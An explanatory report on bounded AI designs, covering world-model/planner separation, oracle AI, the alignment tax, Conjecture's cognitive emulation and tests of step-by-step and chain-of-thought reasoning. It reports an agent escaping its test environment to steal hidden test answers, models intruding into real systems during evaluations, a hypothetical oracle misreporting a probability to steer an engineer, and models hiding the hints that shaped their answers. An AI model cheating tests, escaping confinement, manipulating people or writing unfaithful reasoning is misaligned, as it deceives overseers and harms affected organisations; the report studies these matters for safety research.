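# Bounded AI designs that separate world modelling from planning, and whether they can compete

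## World models, planners and what it means to bound an AI

A bounded AI is an AI system designed to let people state, before they run it, limits on what it can do. Developers of today's strongest systems can state few such limits. They train one large network to turn inputs into outputs or actions, then test it to find out how it behaves. Researchers who favour bounded designs want to build the limits in from the start. Some would assemble an AI from reasoning steps that a person can follow, while others would separate the part that predicts the world from the part that acts on it. Much of the disagreement about these designs is over whether such an AI could do the work that the large networks do.

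Events in the summer of 2026 gave the idea some urgency. An agent running on OpenAI models got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to obtain the hidden answers to its test, as Stokel-Walker reported in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left Anthropic's test machines connected to the internet, so the models did not need to escape, and their instructions described a simulation. A properly sealed network would probably have prevented these incidents, so they do not prove that AI needs a different design. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating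 and coordinating?*, published that September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drew the stronger conclusion that trial-and-error training produces systems that select actions for their effects, and that such misbehaviour could grow more severe as systems become more capable unless developers revisit the principles of training.

### Predicting and choosing

A world model is the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from a given action. A planner uses those predictions and an objective to choose actions. The objective is a rule that gives better outcomes higher scores. An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. Connecting a world model to a planner makes an agent, but a world model alone is not one. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, gives the example of a weather emulator,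 which can simulate the atmosphere many steps ahead without a planner.

The rule for a separated system fits on one line:

a* = argmaxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′), with the sum running over every possible next state s′

Here s is the present state of the world, a is an action the system could take, and s′ is a possible next state. The world model supplies P(s′ | s, a), the probability of s′ given s and a. The objective supplies U(s′), the score of s′. Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible next states gives the action's expected value. "Argmax" means the action with the largest expected value. The planner compares the actions and returns that one as a*.

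For example, the controller of a small dam can release 0, 1 or 2 units of water before a storm. Water kept behind the dam is valuable to farmers, but a fuller reservoir is more likely to flood the valley, and a flood causes a loss of 100.

| Release | Worth of stored water | Flood probability | Expected flood cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8% | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 2% | 2 | 5 |
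| 2 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The planner releases 1 unit. The world model supplies the flood probabilities, and the objective supplies the value of the water and the cost of a flood, so an engineer who disagrees with the decision can ask which number is wrong. Suppose the town below the dam grows until a flood would cost 300. When the engineer changes that one entry, the expected values become −14, 1 and 1.5, and the planner releases 2 units. The world model doesn't need to change because the river behaves as it did before. The engineer can also work out how much the flood cost matters to the decision, since releasing 1 unit is the best choice for any flood cost between 50 and about 267.

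The dam's owners could instead train a policy network. A policy is any rule that gives an action for each situation, and a policy network is a neural network that computes the action directly. Here it would take gauge readings and a weather forecast and output the number of units to release, 0, 1 or 2. The developers might train it to copy a skilled operator, or reward it for good results over thousands of simulated seasons. On the day of the storm it too may release 1 unit, but an inspector won't find the 8% or the 100 written down anywhere in it. The network may well have learned something that works like a flood forecast, because forecasting helps with choosing. If so, the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce both the forecast and the choice. In this report, an end-to-end system is one large network trained to turn inputs directly into outputs or actions, with prediction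 and choice mixed in its weights. When the town grows, the owners have to train the network again, unless the cost of a flood was already one of its inputs.

Chu and Zhang's survey makes the same separation. In its notation, the planner, the policy and the reward use the world model's outputs but are not part of the world model. The survey also sets conditions that a world model must meet to be of much use for planning over many steps. The model's predictions must be consistent over the whole sequence, obey the laws of the domain, and respond sensibly when the action changes.

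The planner needs predictions of what an action will cause, which can differ from what usually accompanies it. Operators release more water when a storm is coming, so in the dam's records the days of heavy release are also the days of flood. A model that had learned only this pattern would forecast quite well on the records, but a planner relying on it would wrongly conclude that opening the gate causes floods.

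Separation has limits. The world model may itself be a network with billions of weights, in which case an inspector can see the 8% prediction but not the reasons for it. The planner's rule also has no check for wrong predictions. If the model mistakenly put the flood risk of holding all the water at 4% instead of 8%, releasing nothing would score 6, and the planner would choose it.

### Two places to put the limit

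One way to bound an AI is to limit how it reasons. Cognitive emulation, a proposal from the company Conjecture, would do this by building an AI from components that reproduce human reasoning steps in a form people can follow. A dam controller built this way would read the water level, estimate the inflow, compare the total with the reservoir's capacity and decide how much water to release, and a hydrologist could check each step.

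The other way to bound an AI is to limit which part may act. Bengio's Scientist AI proposal is to train a predictor that assigns probabilities to statements and does not choose actions. "Tool AI" is an older name for software that gives people information or plans and leaves them to act. At the dam, the system would print the three flood probabilities and an engineer would open the gate.

A system can have one of these limits without another. A controller with perfectly readable reasoning may still operate the gate by itself, and it could flood the valley overnight by following reasoning that anyone reading it the next morning would have questioned. A predictor that nobody can read may have no access to the gate, but its errors can still affect how the gate is operated if an engineer trusts it. It therefore helps to ask exactly what a proposed bound rules out and what enforces it.

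Filters and trained refusals are a weaker kind of limit. Stokel-Walker noted that before the test that ended at Hugging Face, OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacks, to see the models' full capabilities. The models had been capable of such hacks all along. A bound, as used here, is a claim about what the system can do at all, or at least what it can do through the connections its builders have given it.

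A limit on acting also has to cover the whole system, because a few lines of ordinary code are enough to build an agent from the dam's world model. The code gets the three probabilities from the model, computes three expected values, and sends the option with the highest value to the gate. The world model is unchanged, but the system around it now acts. Anyone who vouches for a predictor that does not act is therefore partly vouching for what other people will connect to it.

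### Oracle AI

The idea of taking away an AI's power to act is older than today's large networks. The history chapter *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes how writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom worried about advanced AI from about 2000, at a time when researchers increasingly modelled AI systems as rational agents maximising expected value. Such agents would follow the argmax rule above, but the writers were concerned with machines far more capable than a dam controller. Many of the dangers they identified came from letting such an agent act in the real world or make decisions with large effects.

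One obvious way to bound an AI is to let it act in the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this design, called Oracle AI, in *Thinking inside the box* and found that even it presents considerable challenges. LessWrong's reference page *Oracle AI* lists the topics they covered: physical confinement, or "boxing"; the chance that the oracle would manipulate the people who talk to it; which questions are safe to ask; and utility indifference, which means designing the objective so that the system gains nothing by causing or preventing a chosen event.

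An oracle confined to printing sentences could still manipulate people, because it still uses the argmax to choose which sentence to print. If its objective concerns the outside world, it can pick the sentence with the best expected consequences, which need not be true. Suppose an oracle at the dam has an objective that counts floods and gives no weight to the farmers. It would do best if the engineer released 2 units. It can report two of the flood probabilities honestly and give the third as 5% when it is really 2%. The engineer correctly calculates expected values of 2, 2 and 2.5 from these figures, and releases 2 units.

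Whether the machine has to plan also depends on the question. It needs only a world model to answer "How likely is a flood if we release nothing?" But to answer "How much should we release?", it must compare actions against an objective, which is planning, even though the machine still only prints text. Scientist AI descends from the oracle in that it answers questions, but its proponents want a predictor that does not select its answers for their effects, not just a restricted channel.

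### Competitiveness and the alignment tax

It is easy to make an AI safe by making it useless. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called this the "do nothing" proposal and rejected it because, although it carries no direct risk of catastrophe, it leaves other people to build whatever they would have built anyway. A safe design must also be competitive, meaning good enough and cheap enough that people would use it instead of the alternatives.

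Hubinger called competitiveness a "murky concept" and split it in two. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train an AI this way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the system, if the training works, would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

A design can be affordable to train and still fail on some problems. One of Hubinger's examples is imitative amplification, in which developers repeatedly train a model to imitate a person who answers questions with that model's help. Hubinger expected training by imitation of human language to be affordable for highly cognitive work, such as general decision-making, but less so for fine motor control. The method's performance is also in doubt because it works by breaking hard questions into easier ones. If some problems can be solved only by flashes of insight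 that no such breakdown can reproduce, the finished system will fail on them. Much the same doubt applies to any design that limits an AI to steps a person can follow.

The alignment tax is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up by choosing a safer design over the strongest available one. Paul Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, used the term for what is lost by insisting on AI that is trying to do what people want. In an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. With no tax, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe removes all of its performance, so the choice is between an unsafe AI and no benefit at all. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere in between.

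At the dam, the bounded design requires extra work before the controller runs. Somebody has to pay hydrologists to build and check a flood model, whereas a policy network might have learned from the operators' logs alone. The bounds can also make each later decision worse or slower. If the town council forbids any release that leaves the flood risk above 1%, only the release of 2 units is allowed, and the expected value drops from 5 to 2.5. The council may find that loss acceptable, particularly if it does not trust the figure of 100 for a flood. Requiring an engineer to approve each release would instead slow decisions down, which hardly matters for a decision made once a day but would matter a great deal for one made every second.

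Christiano described two broad ways to reduce the alignment tax: finding algorithms that are inherently easier to align, or finding ways to align the algorithms developers already use. Bounded designs mostly belong to the first group, which puts them at a commercial disadvantage because they have to compete with existing end-to-end systems that developers are still improving. A lab that adds a safety measure to its best model starts from that model's performance, but if it switches to a different architecture, it has to reach that performance again. The expense of doing so is part of the tax even if the finished system is just as good.

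## Cognitive emulation: building AI from human-like steps

Conjecture, a London company, announced cognitive emulation (CoEm) in February 2023. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded the company in March 2022, according to Conjecture's *Our Story*. Leahy and Black had earlier helped to start EleutherAI, an online community that released some of the largest open language models of its day. (A language model is a network trained to predict text, like the ones behind chatbots.)

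Conjecture began with interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, but changed course in late 2022. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) described the new aim as building "predictably boundable systems" rather than AI that people could leave unsupervised to pursue humanity's interests. The company thought boundable systems were a far simpler goal and a useful step towards that kind of AI.

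### Emulating the logic of thought

Conjecture wanted an AI to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." A strong human player considers a handful of moves, notices a threat to the queen, and can explain the chosen move to a pupil. AlphaZero, a chess program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, is far stronger than any person but cannot explain its moves this way.

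In computer science, emulation means making one system behave like another without copying its internals. An emulator for an old games console runs the console's games without reproducing its circuits. A CoEm would likewise reproduce the steps of human reasoning without simulating neurons. Each step could be ordinary code or a neural network, as long as its output matched what a person would logically conclude and it did nothing else unseen. Conjecture called such hidden behaviour a "leak" and compared its approach to the programming language Rust, which prevents unsafe uses of memory unless the programmer marks the code "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look.

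Cognitive emulation (CoEm) differs from the older idea of a simulated human brain, which the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em". A faithful copy of a trustworthy person should be trustworthy too, but people would have to rely entirely on the copying being faithful, because the copy is as hard to understand as the original brain. Conjecture wanted people to be able to trust a CoEm by inspecting the system itself.

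### Magic, human limits and the swap test

Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean computation that works although nobody knows how. The term covers most modern machine learning and much of human intuition. Developers of end-to-end systems mostly gain new abilities by adding Magic. They train a larger network and find out afterwards what it can do. Conjecture accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted builders to use as little as possible and to record where and why they used it.

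At the dam described earlier, forecasting inflow from radar images might require a neural network, but the simple arithmetic that follows would not. A CoEm builder would use the network only for the forecast and write the rest as code. After a bad release of water, an engineer could check the code. If it was correct, the fault would have to be in the forecast or the gauge readings.

Conjecture hoped that developers who understood the parts of their system much better could predict what the whole could do and keep its abilities within the human range, which people know from experience. Users discovered many of the abilities of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, long after its release. Developers who learn what a model can do only after releasing it may also learn too late that it has become dangerous.

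Conjecture proposed a test for whether a system is really a CoEm. If CoEms replace some of the people in any arrangement, it should keep working without a drastic change in behaviour. The company considered this a good way to tell a CoEm from "slightly fancier unaligned AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

Suppose an engineer at the dam proposes each release, a supervisor approves it, and an inspector reads the log once a year. If a CoEm replaces the engineer, its proposals should arrive at about the same pace, with reasons the supervisor can follow and the kinds of mistakes the inspector knows how to find. A policy network might choose better releases on average and still fail this test. If it adjusted the gate a thousand times a day without giving reasons, the supervisor's approval would become a formality. The test is demanding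 because it covers the supervisor and the inspector as well as the machine, and includes once-in-a-century storms. Conjecture's proposal gives no procedure for running it and does not define how much change counts as drastic.

Conjecture also wanted a CoEm to be able to take on many different tasks. People can do this to some degree. Workers take on all kinds of jobs for pay, and speedrunners put enormous effort into finishing a video game a few seconds faster. The company expected this flexibility to come fairly naturally with human-like reasoning, and expected that builders could largely leave out emotions, values and desires.

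Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) turned these ideas into four things to avoid: models scaled up without a cap, autonomous agents or swarms of them, big black boxes, and unsupervised training of end-to-end policies. Avoiding the last comes close to separating the world model from the planner. Conjecture accepted using gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, to learn about the world, but objected to using it to produce the rule for acting, because the system's goals would then come from a process that nobody understands. In place of one powerful model, the company proposed libraries of human-level routines, with a person involved as the system built new ones.

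### Tools and a language

Conjecture published its first detailed plan in December 2024. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) laid out five phases, some of which were already under way in parallel. The product, which they called "cognitive software", would do jobs that a manager can explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but that no programmer can spell out in ordinary code, such as sorting letters of complaint by urgency.

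They complained that nobody can maintain current AI like software. They retold an online account by someone who had worked on Oracle's database, a program of millions of lines so tangled that changing one line meant running millions of tests, which took days. Oracle's engineers could still test one small part at a time, whereas developers of a neural network can only evaluate the whole thing, and fixing one bad result often spoils a different result without warning.

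The first phase, which built infrastructure, adds little safety by itself. Conjecture's researchers had found that databases, logins and servers slowed them down more than a shortage of ideas did, so the company built a platform, Tactics.dev, to handle those chores. Users write small programs called tactics, which other software can call. One example in the roadmap is a single line that prompts a language model for a random fluffy mammal and stores the answer.

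The second phase was CTAC (Cognitive Tactics), a programming language for writing scaffolds, which are ordinary, inspectable code that calls a model and controls how its answers are used. Leahy and Alfour took inspiration from Ltac, a language for directing Coq, a program that helps mathematicians build and check proofs. Ltac's "try" command attempts a step and, if it fails, restores the unfinished proof to its earlier state. In most languages, a programmer would have to save and restore the whole program's state by hand.

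Leahy and Alfour wanted commands of this kind for working with language models. One would review a program's recent steps and, if something seemed wrong, pause the program until a person had checked it. A "reify" command would turn a record of steps into a tactic for later use. They also hoped to track uncertainty throughout a program and to control exactly what information each call to the model includes. That control could help with safety as well as convenience, since a model that never receives the password for the dam's gate can't reveal it. CTAC was usable in December 2024, but its makers described it as an early proof of concept, far from complete.

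### Voyager and its library of skills

In the third phase, the system would grow by adding readable programs. Leahy and Alfour called this horizontal scaling, which means taking on more tasks of about the same difficulty without making the underlying model more powerful. An early inspiration was Voyager, a research system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft.

Voyager sends GPT-4 a series of prompts, and GPT-4 replies with short JavaScript programs. Each program, or "skill", uses a set of commands to carry out a task in the game. Later skills can call earlier ones, so the system can build up to harder tasks. GPT-4 acts in the game only through these programs. Leahy and Alfour called this a "crystalline learning system" because it stores what it learns in separate pieces of code rather than in a network's weights.

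For example, crafting a chest in Minecraft takes eight wooden planks. A skill for crafting one could count the planks, call an older skill to collect wood if there were fewer than eight, and then issue the crafting command. Anyone who knows some JavaScript could read the code before it ran and might notice that it never checks for monsters on the way to the trees. If the flaw is in the wood-collecting skill, correcting it once fixes every skill that calls it.

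Readers of such a library can see what the system has learned to do and which skills depend on which. But GPT-4's reasons for writing a particular skill stay hidden in its weights, and the library doesn't show what it will write next. For example, a reader can't predict from a program for mining coal whether the next one will demolish another player's house. Leahy and Alfour recognized this problem when they imagined a version of Voyager that could use an ordinary computer's keyboard and mouse. They called it "quite unsafe" by default, with no bound on what it might learn or do.

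Leahy and Alfour thought the bound would be easy to add because the skills are ordinary programs. People could write the skills themselves, or check them by reading the code before it runs, watching and pausing it while it runs, or studying the record afterwards. Automatic measures could also help, such as cyclomatic complexity, which Leahy and Alfour wanted to revive. It counts the independent paths through a program. A program with no branches scores 1, and each simple "if" adds 1. A reviewer might, for example, send back any skill that scored above 10.

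Voyager's skill library got worse as it grew. Leahy and Alfour found sensible skills in it, such as "craftChest" and "mineCoalOre", and then badly designed ones, such as "catchFiveFishSafely", "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". The last of these names fixes the ore and the number of blocks, and "V2" suggests that the library kept a second attempt alongside the first. A good programmer would write one mining skill and let the caller choose the ore, tool and quantity. With eight ores, four pickaxes and quantities from one to ten, covering every combination separately would take 320 programs. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would need about 53 hours to read them, and would have to correct any error common to all of them 320 times.

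Each of those programs might be readable, but nobody would have read them all. Leahy and Alfour considered this the main problem for the third phase to solve. Their remedies included better type systems (rules that catch certain mistakes before a program runs), better debuggers and, eventually, reliable reviews by AI. AI review would save the most labour, but unless the reviewing AI was itself understandable, it would reintroduce Magic into the step meant to control it.

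### Teaching a model on purpose

Code is a poor way to store some abilities. A task may leave too little time for a long chain of steps, depend on a style that nobody could write down as rules, or draw on facts the model should simply know. The fourth phase, vertical scaling, would therefore change the model itself so that the system can do harder tasks.

Developers normally teach a model something new by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They then check whether its scores went up. Leahy and Alfour wanted a more deliberate method. A developer would add one piece of knowledge, check whether and how the model had absorbed it, look for changes in the rest of the model's knowledge, and undo the addition if it had unintended effects. If a developer taught the model at the dam about a new housing estate, its estimates of flood damage should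 change for that estate and stay the same for the farms upstream.

A model trained on much of the internet is a bad starting point for this, because nobody can list what it has learned. Leahy and Alfour thought that reverse engineering such a model seemed hopeless. They speculatively proposed an Empty Language Model, which developers would first train on patterns without facts. Developers would then add the facts an application needed one at a time, recording each fact and what the model generalised from it. Leahy and Alfour called the record of generalisations "cognitive provenance". In their example, a model learns human psychology from programmers' comments in code. A coding assistant that had demonstrably not learned any psychology would be less able to manipulate its users.

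It isn't clear how far anyone could separate patterns from facts. "Unsupported things fall" is both a fact about the world and a pattern that a model would need to make sense of most stories. Training on invented text might avoid real facts, but the model would still have to learn to reason from it about as well as ordinary models learn from real text. Conjecture did not test this. Leahy and Alfour wrote that a true Empty Language Model was too expensive for the company, which instead studied fine-tuning and tried to predict how a model would generalise from what it was taught. They reported significant progress but gave no results.

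The fifth phase was cognitive emulation itself, in which programs would follow human methods even on large problems. For example, mathematicians mostly pass on their techniques for difficult proofs by word of mouth. A major milestone would be to capture such intuitions well enough for programs to reuse them. Experts would teach the system through a long exchange and come to understand their own subject better by doing so. Leahy and Alfour deferred the questions of what human cognition consists of and how to reproduce it.

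### Why human-like steps might be safer

People have long experience of how human reasoning goes wrong and have built institutions to cope with it. For example, a second engineer at a dam may check a gauge in case the first is tired and misreads it. This works because two people seldom make the same mistake at the same moment, whereas two copies of one neural network might both misread the gauge because of the same smear on a camera lens. Conjecture expected a CoEm, when in doubt, to fail in human-like ways, so that existing precautions would still be of some use against its errors.

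Readable parts also help people assign responsibility. Leahy and Alfour asked readers to imagine that a Facebook programmer had written a line of code that made posts by members of an ethnic minority less popular. A court could find the line, establish who wrote and approved it, and clear everyone else. If a trained network ranks the posts instead, there is no such line, and the company can blame the algorithm. They argued that people take more care when others can trace a failure to them.

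Conjecture concluded that a well-made CoEm would replace the risk of misalignment, where an AI pursues something its makers did not intend, with the risk of misuse, where a person directs it to do harm. The company expected that developers would always have a clear overview of the system's abilities, and that users would have guarantees of what it would do and why, with a chance to intervene. These would be large gains if developers could achieve them.

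### Objections and replies

Outsiders had little to examine at first because Conjecture withheld technical details in 2023, reasoning that most other developers were racing towards AI as powerful and general as possible. Later that year, anonymous critics, including an AI safety researcher, called the project "incredibly ambitious" in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* and doubted that it was tractable. They argued that it would take so much effort and talent that nobody could judge it without knowing how the company planned to carry it out. If publishing the plan was dangerous, they said, Conjecture could have shown it to a few trusted researchers. The 2024 roadmap partly addressed this complaint, since anyone could now try CTAC, but the complaint still applied to the fifth phase, which gives the proposal its name.

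The language models underneath are a more serious problem. The line of code that requests a fluffy mammal is easy to read, but nobody can read how the model picks one. The same would be true, with more at stake, if the line requested the amount of water to release. A scaffold usefully limits what a model's answer can affect, but it doesn't make the model reason like a human. In 2023 Conjecture itself wrote that large language models use logic entirely different from human thought.

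Conjecture's reply was that builders should use such models sparingly, train them for narrow and predictable tasks, and keep track of every place they appear. This works best when the hard part of a job is small. But much of the appeal of language models is that they handle the parts nobody knows how to write down, and in many jobs those parts are most of the work. Conjecture's more complete answer was to control what goes into a model from the start, but the Empty Language Model this required was never built, and the programs Conjecture did build still relied on models whose contents nobody could list.

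Human-like reasoning may not be safe. People commit fraud, start wars and talk themselves into terrible decisions. Conjecture claimed only that people know roughly where human thinking works tolerably well and how bad its failures usually are. It did not claim that humans are inherently aligned, or that human thinking would stay sound in extreme conditions such as 100,000 years of self-improvement.

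That reply is somewhat persuasive for a CoEm that takes over one person's job at one person's speed. It is less persuasive for ten thousand copies working through the night, because the dam's supervisor and yearly inspection are meant for a staff of ordinary size. Conjecture also noted that laws and institutions are built on the assumption that people have emotional, cultural and self-preserving limits as well as limits on ability. An engineer is careful partly because they fear prison and partly because they don't want the neighbours to drown. But if builders leave out emotions, values and desires, as Conjecture expected they largely could, they may remove some of what made the engineer safe to employ. They would then have to replace it with something else, which would make the swap test harder to pass.

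Leahy conceded in a 2023 interview with Gus Docker on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that the bound would not hold by itself. Leahy expected that someone could make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent just by changing variables. The safety argument would then fail, with fatal results. Leahy's standard was that the system should not kill a responsible user who follows the exact protocol, even when the user asks for something extraordinary. The uses Leahy had in mind included doing science and running a company, which are open-ended jobs with constant commercial pressure to loosen the limits.

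If the operator can raise a CoEm's human-level limit by changing a setting, that limit is weaker than a bound in the sense used here. Conjecture first wrote that CoEms would limit a system's intelligence, then corrected this in a footnote to say that they would "allow the user to limit" it. The company did not present CoEm as a solution to misuse. It compared the choice to one between a world where everything always blows up and a world where it is possible for things not to. Careful users would gain a great deal from the second world, but they would still need a way to stop careless ones, which is partly why the 2024 roadmap assumes that society chooses not to go straight for superintelligence.

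### What Conjecture built, and what became of it

Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. Many of its interpretability researchers left after it turned to cognitive emulation. The critics estimated that about a third of the staff was working on products. The first product, a speech transcription tool called Verbalize, came out in early 2023. The critics found it easy to use but thought it seemed no more powerful than free alternatives such as OpenAI's Whisper.

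The work closest to cognitive emulation was Tactics.dev, CTAC and some internal tools for examining neural networks that Conjecture had not yet released widely. Leahy and Alfour said in 2024 that they had done a fair amount of work on the fourth and fifth phases. They did not report how well CTAC programs performed compared with an end-to-end system on the same tasks, or describe a case of a CoEm replacing a person.

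In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. Leahy stepped down as chief executive and became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. In June Conjecture's website still described cognitive emulation as current work, but listed no article newer than the December 2024 roadmap.

Conjecture's closure is weak evidence against cognitive emulation, since start-ups close for many reasons. But it leaves the idea without the company that was developing it and without a working example. The best evidence on whether AI can reason well in small steps that people can follow comes from other researchers, who have tested parts of the idea separately.

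## Tests of reasoning in small readable steps

Cognitive emulation depends on the claims that people can split hard tasks into steps small enough to check and that the steps an AI writes down actually produce its answer. The first research on splitting tasks used people in place of machines.

### Factored cognition

Factored cognition means dividing a question among workers who each see only a small part of it. At the dam, one worker might read the rain gauges, another might estimate the inflow, and a third might compare two numbers without knowing that they describe a reservoir. If this works for hard questions, people can check every step and don't have to trust any single worker with the whole decision.

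The research organisation Ought spent several years studying when reasoning in small steps works. At one point, more than 60 people together spent over 150 hours a week on its experiments. In one trial, Ought wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. An argument for a false claim should contain at least one implausible step, which participants should be able to catch. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* reports that they caught some, but disagreed so much about which steps were valid that Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps. Ought hoped that larger trees of questions and better guidelines would help. The trial suggests that even a short step can be difficult to judge out of context, though it doesn't show that hard tasks can't be split.

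Some parts of a problem can be solved separately from the rest. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes a trial in which people worked on a problem in ten-minute turns. One problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a participant could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

Small errors also add up over a chain of steps. EleutherAI had GPT-3 evaluate arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. With one level of nesting, the model got 66% right when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, the figures fell to 17% and under 2%. Working in steps helped at every level, but every step has to be right. If each step is right 95% of the time and nobody catches the errors, a chain of 20 steps is right only about 36% of the time.

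### Iterated Decomposition

Ought later replaced the workers with language models. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes programs that answer questions about scientific papers for Elicit, Ought's research assistant. A developer starts by splitting the task into simple steps, such as finding the relevant paragraph and then answering from it. The developer then runs the program on papers with known answers, uses a record of every call to find the step that failed, and improves that step, often by splitting it further.

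One task was to decide whether a medical trial had used a placebo. Elicit's existing method picked one paragraph and answered from it. It got 14 of 48 trials wrong, and the records showed that in all 14 it had missed the paragraph that stated the answer most clearly. The improved program questioned the model about every paragraph and combined the answers.

| Task | Simpler method | After iterated decomposition |
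|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? (48 trials) | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? (20 trials) | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? (135 groups) | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The gains are large, but the result for describing placebos comes from only 20 trials, where correct answers rose from 5 to 13. A simple keyword search also scored 94% on detecting whether there was a placebo, but only 10% on identifying what it was.

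The developers had built part of the program to follow how they read such papers themselves, by identifying each group of patients and asking whether one of the groups had received a placebo. Because the program recorded its steps in readable form, they could easily see that this part contributed almost nothing and that nearly all the improvement came from questioning the model about each paragraph.

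Reppert and colleagues wrote that splitting complex tasks into steps was ahead because the models of the time were too weak to do them in one go. They expected that, without much better tools, training models on outcomes would eventually "crush" splitting on performance.

### Splitting tasks among stronger models

Recent comparisons mostly support them. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026) compares ways of writing code with a strong model and a cheap one. A single call to the strong model solved 90.2% of the harder tasks. Pipelines that divided the work into stages solved no more of these tasks and cost about three times as much. A pipeline that gave the planning and reviewing to the cheap model solved fewer and cost 28% more than the single call.

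In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) identified where such pipelines lose accuracy by testing 21 openly available models on mathematics problems. In the strict version of their main pipeline, the first of four stages receives the problem, and each later stage receives only the previous stage's output, much as Ought's workers saw only their own part. In the other version, every stage also receives the original problem. Both versions use the same model, stages and instructions.

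| Model | Stages see only the previous output | Stages also see the problem | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The stages left information out of their messages. A stage that lists a problem's numbers may record "40 litres" and "twice" but not what is twice as large as what. In a three-stage pipeline, telling gemma-3-12B to keep "every relationship stated between" the numbers cut the loss from 36.5 points to 7. Blanking out nearly all the words of the problem while keeping its length recovered none of the loss, so the missing content caused it.

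These are the clearest figures on how much readable hand-offs reduce performance. The single call did better because it could look back at the whole problem while it worked. It also wrote out its reasoning, so using words did not cause the loss. Showing every stage the problem recovers much of the loss, but it also gives the person checking a stage more to read and think about, which splitting was supposed to avoid. The largest of the 21 models has 24 billion parameters, so the losses may be smaller for the strongest models.

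Splitting can still win when a task involves so much material that a single model loses track of it. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a mathematical model of the trade-off. For agents that take one step at a time, splitting eventually wins if and only if

a∞ > h

where a∞ is the avoidable loss that a single agent suffers as its context grows very long, and h is the cost of one hand-off. If long material costs the agent 12 points and a hand-off costs 5, splitting pays on long enough tasks. If long material costs only 3, it never does. This would explain why splitting helped Elicit, whose model did poorly when Reppert and colleagues pasted a whole paper into the prompt. As models get better at using long documents, a∞ shrinks.

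A careful split can also make the model's strength almost irrelevant. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), models ranging from half a billion parameters to Anthropic's Claude Fable scored about the same on four of five tasks once the program around them supplied the structure. On the fifth, naming an unlabelled shape from its description, accuracy rose from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for Fable. The small models did well on the other tasks because a human author had already provided such labels, which was the part that needed a strong model.

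### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Most strong models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a network can do only limited computation in one pass, so the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in for the next step. The text is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, but a model can also write a sensible argument for an answer it reached some other way.

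Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question. For example, they ask a multiple-choice chemistry question and the model picks B. They ask again with an added line suggesting that the answer is C, and the model picks C. The hint very probably caused the change, so faithful reasoning should mention it. If the model gives only chemical reasons for choosing C, the researchers count the reasoning as unfaithful. The score is the share of changed answers for which the reasoning mentions the hint.

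Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models mention the hints that influence them, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a reader could not treat detail as a sign of honesty. When the rewards in further training led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

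Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models, asking each of 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models' scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The figures are imprecise, because three ways of judging whether the same reasoning mentioned the hint gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. But differences of 50 points between models are too large for the judging method to explain.

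How often a model mentions a hint also depends on what the hint contains. In a study that Young reviews, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This is reassuring for anyone watching for harm, but much less so for an engineer who wants to know why the model recommended releasing water.

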